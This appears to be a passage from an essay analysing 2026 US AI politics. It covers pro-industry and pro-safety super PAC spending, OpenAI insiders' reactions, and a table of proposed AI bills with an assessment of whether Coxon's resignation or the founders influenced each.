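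Leading the Future's best-known fight was in New York, where it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who wanted stricter rules for AI companies. Bores lost his 2026 congressional primary. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the same companies, so the money removed an opponent without producing a nominee who opposed regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. The group had even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a bill that would require an off switch in AI systems.

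Brockman and his wife had promised the super PAC $50 million and paid half. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman told colleagues in June that he felt terrible about how the group had distracted them and had no plans to give more. By then, some OpenAI employees had turned against the super PAC, and several gave a total of more than $200,000 to a rival one. The employees did this without resigning, and it is one of the clearest cases in 2026 of insiders changing an executive's decision.

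Groups that favour regulation were raising money too. In October one called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to help Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has written AI safety bills. Leading the Future had disclosed about $4.65 million of spending over the previous month. The fight was therefore partly between AI companies, and Anthropic's money may have paid for some of the AI safety advertisements that voters saw. The founders' own organisations could not take part because they are charities.

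By October some candidates were talking much as Coxon had. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI "the existential crisis of our time". The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and Irwin write for, later judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, but that AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. Even if the new Congress regulates AI, people who had never heard of Kokotajlo could have helped elect it because they were angry about electricity bills or Trump.

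### Bills and promises

The table lists the main proposals and commitments from the second half of 2026 and the evidence linking each to the founders or Coxon.

| Measure | What it would do | Link to the founders or Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| New York City bills | Make companies disclose information about AI tools, require third-party approval of AI systems, and give whistleblowers a share of fines | Documented contact, since the council asked Coxon to testify and listed Kokotajlo as a witness; any effect on the bills is only plausible |
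| Kill-switch bill (Lieu and Moran) | Require an off switch that people can operate | None documented |
| Pause bill (Sanders and Casar) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Plausible; Sanders announced it within days of Coxon's post and had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo |
| Testing bill (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models | One newspaper credits Coxon |
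| Two audit bills that OpenAI supports | Force AI companies to accept independent audits | Plausible; they share AVERI's main aim |
| Calls by company chiefs for a slowdown | No binding effect | Plausible for Coxon as the trigger |
| Pause in OpenAI's training | Stopped some work while the company investigated | None documented; Altman cited the break-in |
| Safety standards body planned by three companies | Set common standards | Plausible at most |

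The testing bill would be the most impressive result, because it would let regulators stop a company from releasing a model. The News International reported it on 12 September and credited Coxon's resignation with bringing the three senators together. A day earlier, Solender wrote in Axios that Congress still had only "concepts of a plan", and did not mention such a bill. Senators can move quickly, so the two reports could both be right, but one report is too little evidence to credit Coxon with the bill.

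Coxon probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their opinions. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed within days of his post that development needed to slow, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and Altman had already talked of pacing progress. The post had 100 million views, which made it awkward for them to say nothing, and perhaps easier for each to speak without looking weaker than his rivals.

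The causes of the training pauses are slightly less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern that included the employees' letter. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to stop. The break-in must have come before the letter, since it also alarmed many of the people who signed. Outside forecasters had warned for years that something like the break-in might happen, but OpenAI paused only after one happened.

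AVERI, Brundage's group, has the best claim to have influenced the audit bills, because independent audits are its main cause and OpenAI's support for them would have been surprising a few years ago. Yildirim reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, announced this support in September. Lehane had also helped to found Leading the Future. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed OpenAI that summer, which gave it reason enough to welcome rules that would also bind its competitors. AVERI may have shaped what legislators mean by an audit, and comparing the bills' definitions with its published framework would help test this.

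The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will mostly determine whether any of the federal bills becomes law. Several members want a special committee on AI, and Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance, although Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, had not decided whether to support it. A bill that passed both houses would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
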